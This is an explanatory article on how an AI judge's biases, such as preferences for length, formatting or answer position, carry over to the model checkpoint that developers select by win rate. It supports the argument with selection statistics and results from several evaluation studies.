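# How the biases of AI judges pass to the model versions they select

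## How is an AI judge used to choose between versions of a model?

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its developers usually train more than one version, varying the training data, the length of training or some numerical setting, and then decide which to keep. When a task has a checkable answer, as in arithmetic, they can count each version's correct answers. But much of what people ask of a chat assistant, such as an explanation, a letter or advice about a trip, has no answer key. Human readers can compare answers of that kind, but they are slow and expensive, so developers often use an AI judge (also called "LLM-as-a-judge" in the technical literature). An AI judge is a second language model that developers prompt to score an answer or pick the better of two.

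If the judge has a preference unrelated to quality, such as for long answers, the version with the longest answers has an advantage in the comparison, and the developers may well keep it. This can happen even if no version was trained on the judge's verdicts, because the judge affects which finished version the developers choose without changing any version's weights (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts). Here, "inherited bias" means the difference in a trait, such as length or confidence, between the version a biased judge picks and the one an unbiased judge would pick.

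### A sweep of fifteen checkpoints

Kaur, Park and colleagues (2024) describe one such choice in detail in *Instruct-SkillMix*. They had GPT-4-Turbo, a model from OpenAI, write several thousand questions with answers, each meant to exercise a particular pair of skills. They then used these for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples of the desired behaviour. In the run discussed here, they trained Mistral-7B-Base-v0.2, an open model with about seven billion parameters, for 15 passes over 4,000 examples.

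An epoch is one pass over the examples. After each epoch the team saved a checkpoint, a copy of the model's weights, so a single run produced 15 complete models that differed only in how long they had trained. A hyperparameter is a setting that developers fix before training, such as the number of epochs or the learning rate, which governs how far each update moves the weights. A sweep is a set of runs or checkpoints that differ in such settings, which developers compare in order to keep one. Each member of the set is a candidate. Sweeps over small models take little compute. Kaur and colleagues needed about 15 minutes on four H100 processors to train a model of this size for 15 epochs on 1,000 examples, so it is easy to produce candidates and harder to tell them apart.

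For that they set aside 100 prompts from their own dataset. Each checkpoint answered all 100. A GPT-4-Turbo judge then compared each answer with a reference answer to the same prompt, also the work of GPT-4-Turbo, and returned a verdict on which was better. This is pairwise scoring, and the fixed set of reference answers is the baseline. The usual summary is the win rate, the share of prompts on which the judge prefers the candidate's answer to the baseline's, with ties counting as half. For a candidate $c$ and $n$ prompts,

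$$\mathrm{WR}(c)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i ,$$

where $s_i$ is 1 if the judge prefers the candidate's answer to prompt $i$, ½ for a tie and 0 otherwise. A win rate of 50% means that, on balance, the judge puts the candidate level with the baseline. Kaur and colleagues ranked their checkpoints by a variant, the length-controlled win rate, which uses a regression to estimate what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long.

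The other common format is single-answer scoring, in which the judge scores one answer at a time. In MT-Bench, for example, GPT-4 scores answers to 80 multi-turn questions out of 10. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) includes a prompt of this type, taken from earlier work. The judge adds a point if the answer is relevant, another if it covers a substantial part of the question, and so on up to five. The fourth point requires, among other things, that the answer be well organised and clearly written from an AI assistant's perspective, so the score combines content and style. Chen and colleagues used these scores to build training data, not to choose a model, and they suspected that the scale was too coarse to distinguish between answers once most of them were good. Pairwise scoring pushes the judge to choose between answers of similar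 quality, but it requires a baseline, and the judge has to read the two answers in some order.

### Why the lowest validation loss is a poor guide

There is an older way to choose a checkpoint, and it needs no judge. The developers hold back some examples and compute how much probability each checkpoint gives to the reference answers, token by token. With prompts $x_i$, reference answers $y_i$ and $N$ reference tokens in all, the validation loss of a checkpoint is

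$$L(c)=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\log p_c\left(y_{ij}\mid x_i,\,y_{i,<j}\right).$$

A lower loss means that the checkpoint assigns a higher probability to the reference answers. The model generates no text in this calculation. At each position, it is given the reference answer up to that point, and only the probability it assigns to the next reference token counts. But when the model answers a user, it builds on its own earlier words, and a request for, say, a lesson plan has many good answers besides the reference.

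In the *Instruct-SkillMix* run the two measures parted early.

| Epoch | Validation loss | Length-controlled win rate, 100 held-out prompts | Length-controlled win rate, AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.21 | 20.7% | 14.8% |
| 2 | 1.18 | 20.4% | 16.5% |
| 5 | 1.30 | 37.0% | 28.2% |
| 7 | 1.61 | 45.5% | 29.7% |
| 9 | 1.97 | 45.6% | 29.9% |
| 10 | 2.11 | 39.5% | 28.8% |
| 11 | 2.19 | 52.8% | 29.8% |
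| 12 | 2.23 | 42.8% | 28.1% |
| 15 | 2.24 | 44.1% | 30.8% |

Loss reached its minimum of 1.18 at epoch 2 and had climbed to 2.19 by epoch 11. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, the typical probability of a reference token fell from about 31% to about 11%. The win rate on held-out prompts more than doubled over the same epochs. The loss probably rose because a model trained many times on the same 4,000 examples assigns very high probability to its own phrasing. The logarithm then makes the loss large wherever the reference answer uses other words, whether or not the model's own answer is good.

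The same divergence also occurs without an AI judge. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, re-examined 60 fine-tuning runs on mathematics, in which a program could check each answer against the key. In each run they chose a checkpoint using validation problems and measured it on separate test problems. The checkpoint with the lowest loss scored 0.70 percentage points below the last checkpoint of the run (95% interval 0.09 to 1.37). Choosing by accuracy on the validation problems gave a score 0.71 points higher than choosing by loss. *AdaTutor* (2026), a paper on tutoring models, reports a larger gap, with 88.55% accuracy for the lowest-loss checkpoint and 91.92% for the one with the best results in complete tutoring conversations. Both figures come from the validation data used to choose the checkpoints, so the second probably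 overstates the gain.

### What the judge's choice was worth

Kaur and colleagues kept the checkpoint from epoch 11, which had the highest length-controlled win rate on the held-out prompts, 52.8%. The checkpoints on either side of it scored 39.5% and 42.8%. With 100 prompts, a plain win rate has a standard error of four or five percentage points, so part of the jump was probably luck.

A second test supports this. AlpacaEval 2 is a public benchmark of 805 prompts, with GPT-4-Turbo as both the source of the baseline answers and the judge. Epoch 11 scored 29.8% on it, and all nine checkpoints from epoch 7 to epoch 15 scored between 28.1% and 30.8%. Its earlier lead of ten points or more over the neighbouring epochs had shrunk to one or two. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. The best candidate's score tends to overstate its true merit because luck helped it win.

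The judge had still been useful. Selecting by lowest loss would have picked epoch 2, which scored 16.5% on AlpacaEval 2, so choosing by judged answers nearly doubled the result. The judge did well at ruling out the early, undertrained checkpoints, but its ranking of the later ones on 100 prompts carried little information. The team would have lost nothing on AlpacaEval 2 by keeping epoch 15 without using a judge. Chang and colleagues found the same pattern in their mathematics runs. In their wider collection of 75 runs, the best and worst checkpoints of a run differed by a median of 3.5 points in accuracy. Yet in the 60 runs just described, selection by generated answers beat the last checkpoint by 0.01 points, with an interval from −0.33 to +0.35. They call the gain unresolved rather than zero, which is fair given the width of that interval. This is indirect evidence about AI judges, since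 Chang and colleagues scored answers by exact match. But it suggests that many real choices are between nearly equal candidates, where a small preference of the judge could decide which one is selected.

AlpacaEval 2 was also a weaker check than it looks, because Kaur and colleagues used the same GPT-4-Turbo grader to choose the checkpoint and to score it again. The prompts were new, so the test could expose luck with the first 100, but it could not distinguish a better model from one that merely suits the grader. If the grader gives extra credit for headings, for example, the checkpoint with the most headings would tend to lead on both the held-out prompts and AlpacaEval 2, and the agreement would look like confirmation.

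The team also tested its chosen models on two other chat benchmarks, MT-Bench and WildBench, but the judges were other versions of GPT-4, and the epoch-by-epoch comparison covers only AlpacaEval 2. The choice of checkpoint also mattered because the paper's headline result came from one that the team chose by held-out performance. That checkpoint, a small Llama 3 model, had a length-controlled win rate of 42.8%, ahead of the 40.5% listed for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus.

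### Stopping, tuning and searching

The simplest use of a judge is to choose among the checkpoints of a finished run, but its verdicts can also be used to decide when a run ends. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), by researchers at Meta and New York University, describes training Llama 2 and Llama 3 models to obey a word limit. The team used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers in which one is marked as preferred. They saved a checkpoint every 200 steps and at the end of each epoch, and had GPT-4-Turbo judge each checkpoint's answers to 253 validation prompts.

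The team compared each checkpoint's answers with the previous checkpoint's on the ordinary prompts. They also used a second copy of the prompts with a word limit added, and compared the checkpoint's answers there with answers of suitable length, each from one of three strong commercial models. They averaged the two win rates and stopped training when the average fell.

A win rate against the previous checkpoint measures progress since the last save, which makes the stopping rule a little odd. If one checkpoint beats its predecessor on 60% of prompts and the next beats that one on 55%, the win rate has fallen even though the judge still rates each checkpoint as better than the last. Changing the opponent can also compound bias, because each checkpoint can gain credit again for answers slightly longer than those of the one before it, whereas a candidate compared with a fixed baseline gets credit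 for its longer answers only once. It is unknown whether this happened in these runs, because the paper doesn't compare them with a run that was judged differently.

Chen and colleagues used an AI judge to set two hyperparameters. Their method improves a DPO-trained model by training it on its own ranking of its answers, so no outside judge supplies the training signal. The first hyperparameter, β, controls how strongly training holds the model near its starting point, and they tried 0.01 and 0.1. The second, γ, is the share of training pairs from the original preference data instead of the model's own output. They tried five values of γ for a model called Zephyr and six for one based on Llama 3. They tuned both hyperparameters on AlpacaEval 2, which was also the main benchmark in their results.

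Only the team's own method had a γ to tune, which gave it more chances to win than the other methods had. The team recognized this and repeated the choice of γ on a second benchmark, Arena-Hard, which has 500 technical problem-solving prompts. The judge on AlpacaEval 2 was GPT-4-Turbo, but for Arena-Hard the team used an open model, Mistral-Large-Instruct-2407, to save money. Both benchmarks led to the same choices, γ = 0.5 for Zephyr and γ = 0.1 for Llama 3.

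The agreement is real but modest. For Llama 3, Arena-Hard gave 39.1% at both γ = 0.1 and γ = 0. For Zephyr, the best setting scored 18.4% and the runner-up 17.6%, each with an error margin of about 1.5 points. Even so, this is a much better check than a second test by the same grader, because a result caused by a preference peculiar to GPT-4-Turbo would have had to appear again with different prompts and a different judge. The check would not detect a preference that both judges share, and the team did not cross-check β at all.

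The most ambitious of these uses is a search for new training methods. In *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024) looked for new training objectives, the formulas that a training run minimises. GPT-4 proposed a formula as computer code. The researchers fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model with it, had GPT-4 judge the model on MT-Bench, and included the score in the prompt for the next proposal. They tested about 100 objectives this way. The judge's scores therefore influenced which objectives were proposed as well as which were selected.

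The top objective on MT-Bench scored 7.978 out of 10, against 7.888 for ordinary DPO. On AlpacaEval 2 the order reversed. Against the model from before this last stage of training, the MT-Bench winner had a win rate of 72.1% and DPO had 78.7%, with standard errors of about 1.4 and 1.3 points. Against GPT-4's answers, the two were too close to separate, at 10.7% and 11.2%. Lu and colleagues also list MT-Bench scores for two models trained with the same DPO objective, their own and the official release, and these differ by 0.078. The best and worst of the seven discovered objectives in their table differ by the same amount. A ranking based on such small differences may reflect chance, or some trait that MT-Bench happens to reward, about as easily as quality.

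The researchers tested all seven on three further tasks and recommended the one ranked sixth on MT-Bench, rather than the top scorer, because it did consistently well on those tasks. They named it DiscoPOP. On AlpacaEval 2, its win rate against GPT-4's answers was 13.2%. However, the further tasks had become part of the selection, and GPT-4 judged two of them. A sentiment classifier scored the third, which was writing positive film reviews.

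### Documented practice in 2025 and 2026

The sweeps above date from 2024, and their models and judges are now outdated, but the practice of training many candidates and keeping one has grown. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, compared four training methods and trained 225 models for each. For every pairing of a base model with a dataset, they tried nine combinations of learning rate and β with each of six ways of preparing the training answers, and kept the best of the 54 candidates on a validation split. AlpacaEval 2's AI judge then graded the selected models.

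Chang and colleagues report that people commonly choose a checkpoint by validation loss or by the quality of generated answers on held-out data, with the last checkpoint as a simple alternative. Papers from 2026 reflect the shift towards generated answers, often using accuracy alone when an answer key exists. *InfoMem* (2026), which studies models that work through long documents using a memory, evaluates a checkpoint every two steps during a 120-step run and keeps the one with the highest validation accuracy, or the earlier one in a tie. *AdaTutor* selects by accuracy at the end of five-turn tutoring conversations. Separately, it uses an AI judge, GPT-5.6-Luna, to audit a sample of the student and tutor replies, and human raters mark some of the same replies to check how far the judge agrees with them.

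*PragReST* (2026), which trains models to understand implied meaning, uses an AI judge's scores to choose which version to keep. It trains by reinforcement learning, in which a score for each answer directly changes the model's weights. The judge, a language model about the same size as the one being trained, provides these scores. The run saves a checkpoint at every update, and the same judge scores each checkpoint's answers to a fresh set of questions, 100 per category. An answer counts as correct if the judge's margin in its favour exceeds 0.8, and the checkpoint with the most correct answers is selected. None of these questions appear in the four benchmarks used for the final test, which guards against one kind of leak.

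When the same judge is used to train a model and then to choose between its versions, the choice does not guard against the judge's bias, which can affect both steps. Such a case also cannot show how much selection adds by itself, because training alone could account for any trait in the final model that the judge favours.

These are research papers, each about a single training recipe, and they are weak evidence of how the largest developers choose which versions to release.

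## How does keeping the best score pass a judge's bias to the chosen model?

A model version can have a high win rate because it is better, has a trait the judge favours, or was tested on prompts that happened to suit it. Simple statistics can estimate how much each of these contributed to the winner's score.

### The parts of a score

Write the score of candidate $c$ as

$$Y_c = m + Q_c + B_c + E_c ,$$

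where $m$ is the average score in the sweep and the other terms are departures from that average, in win-rate points. $Q_c$ is quality, meaning the points an unbiased judge would add or subtract. $B_c$ is the judge's reward for a trait such as heavy formatting. If the judge favours headings, a candidate that uses more of them than average has a positive $B_c$, and a plainer candidate has a negative one. $E_c$ is sampling error, the gap between the score on the prompts used and the score the same judge would give over an unlimited supply of similar prompts.

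The developers see only $Y_c$. Repeating the test with new prompts and the same judge changes $E_c$ but not $Q_c$ or $B_c$, so it doesn't help them tell the style reward from quality.

For a win rate near 50% with no ties, the standard deviation of the sampling error is $50/\sqrt{n}$ points, where $n$ is the number of prompts. That is 5 points for 100 prompts and 2.24 for 500. The candidates share some of this error because they answer the same prompts and are compared with the same baseline answers. A batch of prompts on which the baseline is weak, for example, raises every candidate's score. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, separate this shared error from the error specific to each candidate, because shared error cannot change which candidate scores highest. $E_c$ here is the candidate-specific part, so $50/\sqrt{n}$ is probably somewhat too high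 an estimate of its standard deviation.

### What the highest score consists of

Suppose that the three parts vary independently across the sweep and that each follows a normal distribution. Their variances then add up:

$$\sigma_Y^2=\sigma_Q^2+\sigma_B^2+\sigma_E^2 .$$

The highest of $K$ scores exceeds the mean score by $\kappa_K\sigma_Y$ on average, where $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The factor $\kappa_K$ is about 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for sixteen.

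That lead has to come from somewhere. If the candidates are nearly equal in quality but differ a lot in formatting, then a candidate far ahead of the rest is probably ahead because of its formatting. In the normal case the split is exact. On average, each part supplies the same share of the winner's lead as it supplies of the variance. For any part $X$,

$$\text{expected gain in } X=\frac{\sigma_X^2}{\sigma_Y^2}\times\kappa_K\,\sigma_Y .$$

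Animal breeders have used this reasoning since at least the 1930s. Their version is the breeder's equation, $R=h^2S$. The selection differential, $S$, is how much the animals chosen for breeding exceed the herd average. Heritability, $h^2$, is the share of the variation that offspring inherit, and $R$ is the improvement in the next generation. If the bulls and cows a farmer breeds from all weigh 10 kilograms more than the herd average for their sex, and $h^2$ is 0.3, their offspring should grow to weigh about 3 kilograms more than average.

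Hu and Tang apply the equation to language-model systems. The selection differential is the winner's measured lead over the other candidates, and the "offspring" is the same winner tested on new items. They use a program that checks answers against a key, so only accuracy is heritable and the rest of the lead is luck. When an AI judge does the scoring, style is heritable too, because the winner keeps its style on new items as surely as it keeps its quality. Quality and style each have their own $h^2$.

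### Sixteen candidates

In an invented example, a team compares 16 candidates. Across the candidates, quality has a standard deviation of 2 points and the style reward has one of 3 points, and the two are independent. With 500 prompts, sampling error has a standard deviation of 2.24 points. The total variance is 4 + 9 + 5 = 18, so the scores have a standard deviation of about 4.2 points, and the winner's score should exceed the average by about 7.5 points. Quality accounts for 4/18 of that lead, the style reward for 9/18 and sampling error for 5/18.

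| Prompts | Winner's lead over the average | From quality | From style reward | From luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10.9 | 1.1 | 2.6 | 7.2 |
| 500 | 7.5 | 1.7 | 3.7 | 2.1 |
| 2,000 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 4.2 | 0.6 |
| Unlimited | 6.4 | 2.0 | 4.4 | 0 |

A team with 500 prompts would see a lead of 7.5 points, although the winner is only 1.7 points better than the average candidate. With more prompts the luck disappears, and the winner is slightly better but also has more of the style the judge prefers. The ratio of style to quality stays at 9 to 4 however many prompts the team uses. A larger evaluation reduces noise but passes on more of the judge's bias, because the result depends more on the judge's real preferences, including its preference for style.

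The quality lost to the bias also grows with the number of prompts. With 100 prompts, the bias lowers the chosen candidate's quality by less than 0.2 points, because luck already determines most of the choice. With 500 prompts, an unbiased judge would pick a candidate about 2.4 points better than average, and the bias reduces that gain by 0.7 points. With unlimited prompts, the unbiased judge's pick would be 3.5 points better than average, and the bias reduces that gain by nearly 1.6 points.

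These figures are in points of judge reward, but they can be converted into a visible trait such as answer length. Suppose the judge adds one point for every 20 extra words, and the candidates' average answer lengths have a standard deviation of 60 words, which equals the example's standard deviation of 3 points. With 500 prompts, the winner's answers would then be about 75 words longer than the sweep's average. An unbiased judge would not tend to pick long or short candidates, so the 75 words are the inherited bias.

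### How large the winner's curse is in practice

The luck in the example is the winner's curse, which researchers have measured in several settings. Hu and Tang had language models rewrite their own instructions, the standing text that tells a model how to do a task. In each round, a model proposed four rewrites of its current instruction, and the researchers kept the best one if it scored higher than the current instruction. The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types, sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types, and school mathematics. The researchers used 600 held-out items, which played no part in the selection, to measure how good an instruction really was.

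They first tested the breeder's equation. They took runs in which they had scored every rewrite on the 600 items, picked the best rewrite of each round using a random selection set of those items, and measured how much of its lead survived on the other items. With 16 selection items, between 1% and 51% of the lead survived, depending on the model and task. Across nine settings and selection sets of 8 to 256 items, the fraction predicted by the normal model was off by 0.064 on average. The prediction tended to be too high where a few rewrites were disastrously bad, because the effects were then not normally distributed. Using the actual distribution of effects cut the error to 0.034. Both predictions drew on the same data they were compared with, so this is good evidence for the form of the equation but not a test of forecasting.

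The main study, which the researchers planned in writing before it began, covered four combinations of model and task, with eight runs each. Each run had 20 rounds and used the same selection items in every round. The final score on the selection items exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 items and by 1 to 5 points with 256. On the banking task with 16 items, the selection score rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points, a difference too small to distinguish from no change.

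A larger selection set did not always produce a better instruction. For the smaller model, the held-out gain on the question-sorting task rose from 13.7 points with 16 items to 24.2 with 256, but the researchers found no reliable improvement on mathematics.

This study scored rewritten instructions for correctness, without checkpoints or an AI judge. It therefore measures how much luck adds to a winning score, but not how much a judge's preference for a style adds.

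Chang and colleagues ran a similar check on fine-tuned checkpoints, again with an answer key. In 75 training runs, they split the test questions in half at random, chose the most accurate checkpoint on one half, and compared it with the run's last checkpoint on both halves. The chosen checkpoint led by 1.33 points on the half used to choose it but by only 0.05 points on the other, so almost all of the apparent gain was luck.

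Human voters do not remove the problem. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes an experiment on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Two identical copies of one model received scores of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Since the copies had the same quality and style, the difference was due to luck, and it was well within the error margins of about 20 points on each score. Early in 2025, before releasing Llama 4, Meta had 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, which let some developers publish only the score of the version they preferred.

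Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* that what matters is the performance to expect on fresh data if someone ran the whole search again. This measure removes the luck in the winner's score but not the judge's bias. In the example with 500 prompts, a fresh test by the same judge would on average cut the winner's lead from 7.5 points to 5.4, and 3.7 of the remaining 5.4 points would still come from style.

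### When a trait passes to the winner

Selection can pass on a trait only if the candidates differ in it and the judge rewards it.

A judge may strongly favour bullet points, but if every candidate uses them equally often, they cannot affect the ranking. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives the extreme case, a judge that adds the same constant to every answer. Its scores are all wrong and its choices are all right. A sweep over the number of epochs or the learning rate may produce little variation in some traits, while other settings act on a trait directly. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), for instance, describes a training method with a setting that limits the length of answers. Turning the limit off lengthened the answers, raised the plain win rate and lowered the length-controlled win rate. Anyone choosing that setting by plain win rate would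 have had a reason to turn it off. (The models in that work also trained on AI verdicts, so their length did not come from selection alone.)

The judge must also consistently favor one kind of answer for its bias to reach the chosen model, and judges differ in which kind they favor, if any. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared five AI judges. Three preferred longer versions of answers, a Claude model mildly preferred shorter ones, and GPT-4o was close to neutral. The same sweep could therefore select a model that writes long answers under one judge and a model that writes short answers under another.

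Differences among candidates matter more than the strength of the judge's preference. If the judge adds $\beta$ points per unit of a trait $T$, and the trait's standard deviation across the sweep is $\sigma_T$, the winner's expected excess in the trait is

$$\kappa_K\,\frac{\beta\,\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_Y}.$$

The winner's excess length depends on the square of the spread in the candidates' lengths. In the example with 500 prompts, the winner's answers are 75 words longer than average. If the judge's preference were half as strong, the excess would fall to about 47 words. If the candidates' lengths varied half as much, it would fall to about 24. A judge with a modest bias can therefore still have a large effect on a sweep whose members differ widely, so its score on a bias test is not enough to predict the effect.

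### When style and quality go together

The example assumed that style and quality were unrelated, which is often unrealistic. The early checkpoints of a run might be both worse and less well formatted, which would make the correlation positive. A setting that encourages padding might make answers longer and worse, which would make it negative. The general form of the equation replaces the variance of a part with its covariance with the score:

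$$\text{expected gain in } X=\kappa_K\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)}{\sigma_Y}.$$

The table applies this to the same 16 candidates and 500 prompts, with all values in points. The last column gives the inherited bias in the style reward.

| Correlation of style and quality | Winner's gain in quality | Winner's gain in style reward | Inherited bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 3.1 | 4.8 |
| 0 | 1.7 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
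| +0.5 | 2.5 | 4.3 | 2.6 |

If quality and the judge's preferred style are positively correlated, the winner has more of that style than the sweep's average, but the judge's bias explains only part of the difference, because an unbiased judge would also tend to pick a well-formatted candidate. If the correlation is negative, an unbiased judge would pick a plainer candidate than average, so comparing the winner with the average understates the effect of the judge's bias.

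At a correlation of +0.5, the biased judge does slightly better than an unbiased one, whose pick would be about 2.4 points better than average. Style then helps predict quality, which is useful when there are only 500 prompts. With unlimited prompts, the unbiased judge would do better, with a pick 3.5 points above average compared with 2.8 for the biased judge.

When the correlation between quality and the style reward is below about −0.67, the biased judge's winner is on average worse than a candidate picked at random. In general, this can happen when the style reward varies more than quality does and the correlation is below $-\sigma_Q/\sigma_B$. The relevant correlation is the one among the candidates in the sweep. Good answers may be longer than bad ones across all models, but they could still be shorter among fifteen checkpoints of one model.

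### More candidates and more rounds

Adding candidates raises $\kappa_K$ slowly. It is 0.56 for two candidates, 1.03 for four, 1.77 for sixteen and 2.51 for a hundred. For the sweeps of 54 candidates that Matrenok and colleagues ran, it would be about 2.3. Since $\kappa_K$ multiplies quality, style and luck alike, a larger sweep increases all three in the same proportion. With 100 candidates instead of 16, and 500 prompts each, the winner would gain 2.4 points of quality and 5.3 of style.

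That steady proportion depends on the normal distribution. If a few rare candidates exploit a serious fault in the judge, a larger sweep is more likely to include one, and quality can then fall. Wahi gives an invented example with five possible answers. The best answer has a true value of 0.9 and appears 16% of the time, while the answer the scorer rates highest has a true value of 0.1 and appears 0.5% of the time. Keeping the highest-scoring of several draws raises the expected true value from 0.31 for a single draw to a peak of 0.68 for eight. The expected value then falls to 0.63 for 16 draws and about 0.29 for 100, and approaches 0.1 as the number of draws increases. In a second version, the scorer overrates the most common answer, which is worthless, and any selection lowers the expected true value.

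Experiments with real models show a similar widening, though they concern the choice of single answers and use reward models, which are trained to predict preferences. *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs* (2023) treated one reward model's scores as correct and trained other models to imitate it. When an imitator picked the best of $n$ answers, the gap between its score and the original model's score grew with $n$. This is indirect evidence that the gap also grows in sweeps, but weak evidence of how large it gets. Training another candidate takes far more compute than drawing another answer, so few teams will train enough versions to find one that exploits a judge's rarest faults.

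Repeated rounds of selection shift both quality and style more than a single sweep of the same number of candidates. Suppose a team runs three rounds, training four candidates in each and starting each new round from the last winner. If each new group varies around its parent as widely as the last did, then with the variances of the example, each round adds about 1.0 point of quality and 2.2 of style. Three rounds add about 2.9 and 6.6, while a single sweep of 12 candidates would add about 1.5 and 3.5. The breeder's equation describes this case best, because each winner is the parent of the next group and its traits become the new average.

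Real gains would probably be smaller. In Hu and Tang's runs, the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but only 4% to 39% of later rewrites improved on the instruction they started from. Most were worse, and much of the selection consisted of rejecting them.

Luck can build up when every round uses the same items. It does not build up when each round uses fresh prompts, because the winner's earlier luck doesn't help it in the next comparison. Hu and Tang tracked how far the current instruction's selection score exceeded its held-out accuracy, allowing for the initial gap. With 16 items, the excess averaged 7.6 points over the first three rounds and 13.6 points over rounds 11 to 20. With 256 items, the average rose from 0.0 to 1.7 points between the same periods. A style reward would build up even on fresh prompts, but nobody appears to have published comparable measurements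 for one.

### Selection compared with training on verdicts

Selection can pick only from the candidates in the sweep, so a judge that rewards flattery cannot select a flattering model if none of them flatters the user. If one candidate in a thousand would have some trait, a sweep of 16 has about a 1.6% chance of including a candidate with it. The chance of selecting such a candidate can't be higher than that, however strongly the judge favours the trait.

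Training on the judge's verdicts has no such limit. Each update makes the answers the judge preferred a little more likely, and the next answers come from the changed model. Behaviour too rare to appear in any sweep can become common after enough updates, which is Wahi's main distinction between the two methods. Wahi adds that the difference is in what each method can reach in practice, because a language model normally gives every possible text some probability, however tiny. The argument is theoretical, and Wahi reports no new experiments with language models.

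For the same gain in score, selection does not necessarily pass on less of a judge's bias than training on its verdicts. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) compared best-of-$n$ selection of single answers with reinforcement learning, again using one reward model's scores as the true scores. The relation between the score being pursued and the true score was similar for both methods. If the same holds for whole models, a sweep limits the bias mainly because it can raise the score only so far. Repeated rounds weaken that limit, because each round starts from the last winner and new training can extend the range of the trait. A long series of selections then begins to resemble training on the verdicts.

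### Whether anyone has measured inheritance directly

A direct test would have an AI judge choose from a pool of finished checkpoints, then compare the length, formatting or tone of the winner's answers with those of the whole pool and of the checkpoint that unbiased raters would choose. No published experiment appears to have done this. Kaur and colleagues and *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* describe checkpoint selection, but they report scores and costs, not the style of the rejected checkpoints. Some relevant data may well exist. Chang and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Xu, Li and Salas on choosing multimodal checkpoints by "agentic evaluation", and developers who run such sweeps usually have every candidate's answers saved.

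Wahi describes the closest case with an AI judge, a production system in which one prompt revision raised the judge's pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The revision had adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, and the system's precision in finding defects did not change. In the terms used above, nearly the whole gain was $B$, with no measured gain in $Q$. This is a single example, and someone rewrote the prompt between tests, so it is weak evidence of how often a checkpoint sweep would produce the same result.

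The claim that a chosen checkpoint inherits the judge's bias is a prediction. The arithmetic behind it is sound, and Hu and Tang's results support the part about luck. But the size of the effect in a real sweep depends on how strongly current judges reward a trait and how much the checkpoints differ in it.

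## Does position bias affect which version wins?

In pairwise scoring, position bias is a judge's tendency to prefer the answer shown first or last, whatever its content. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reported that most judges favoured the first answer.

Position bias seldom decides which candidate wins a sweep, as long as the judge compares every candidate with the same baseline in the same mix of presentation orders. It mainly makes the candidates harder to tell apart.

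### Why a shared baseline cancels most of the bias

Suppose the judge follows position on a share $p$ of prompts and gives an unbiased verdict on the rest. Let $w$ be the win rate an unbiased judge would report, and $f$ the share of prompts on which the candidate's answer has the favoured place. The measured win rate is

$$\mathrm{WR}=(1-p)\,w+p\,f .$$

If $p$ and $f$ are the same for all candidates, each gets the same bonus $pf$ and the ranking does not change. For example, with $p$ = 30%, two candidates with true win rates of 54% and 50% score 67.8% and 65.0% if they are always in the favoured position, 37.8% and 35.0% if the baseline always is, and 52.8% and 50.0% if the two orders are equally common. The better candidate leads by 2.8 points in all three cases.

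The absolute scores are less reliable. A team that releases a version only if it beats the baseline would accept both candidates under the first arrangement and reject both under the second.

### The cost in prompts

The lead has shrunk from 4 points to 2.8 because 30% of the verdicts don't depend on the answers. The table shows roughly how many prompts a team needs for the expected gap to equal two standard errors, assuming the errors in the two scores are independent.

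| Judge and order | Expected win rates | Prompts | Verdicts per candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No position bias, one order | 54.0% and 50.0% | 1,250 | 1,250 |
| Follows position on 30%, one random order per prompt | 52.8% and 50.0% | 2,550 | 2,550 |
| Follows position on 30%, both orders on every prompt | 52.8% and 50.0% | 1,790 | 3,570 |

If the judge sees the answers to each prompt in one random order, every verdict decided by position is a coin toss, and the team needs about twice as many prompts as with an unbiased judge. Judging every prompt in both orders removes this randomness, because when position decides, the candidate wins once and loses once and so gets exactly half a point. The team then needs only 1.4 times as many prompts as with an unbiased judge, but almost 2.9 times as many verdicts. Which design is better depends on whether good prompts or judge calls are scarcer.

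When a judge chooses an answer by its position, neither style nor quality affects the verdict. If the judge in the earlier example of 16 candidates and 500 prompts did this on 30% of prompts, with one random order for each prompt, the winner's gain in quality would fall from 1.7 points to 1.5 and its gain in style reward from 3.7 to 3.3. Luck would make up more of the winner's lead, as it would with fewer prompts, but the ratio of the style gain to the quality gain would not change.

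The 30% is an assumption, but it can be compared with measured flip rates, the share of pairs on which a judge's verdict changes when the two answers trade places. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports flip rates for 16 judges on MT-Bench and on JudgeBench, a harder set of questions with objectively correct answers. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports them for three small models on 1,120 answer pairs. The last two columns below give the formula's results for these rates, assuming one random order per prompt.

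| Judge | Test pairs | Flip rate | A 4-point gap becomes | Prompts needed, relative to an unbiased judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median of 16 judges | MT-Bench | 9% | 3.6 | 1.2 times |
| Median of 16 judges | JudgeBench | 17% | 3.3 | 1.5 times |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1,120 pairs | 25% | 3.0 | 1.8 times |
| GPT-4o-mini | JudgeBench | 38% | 2.5 | 2.6 times |
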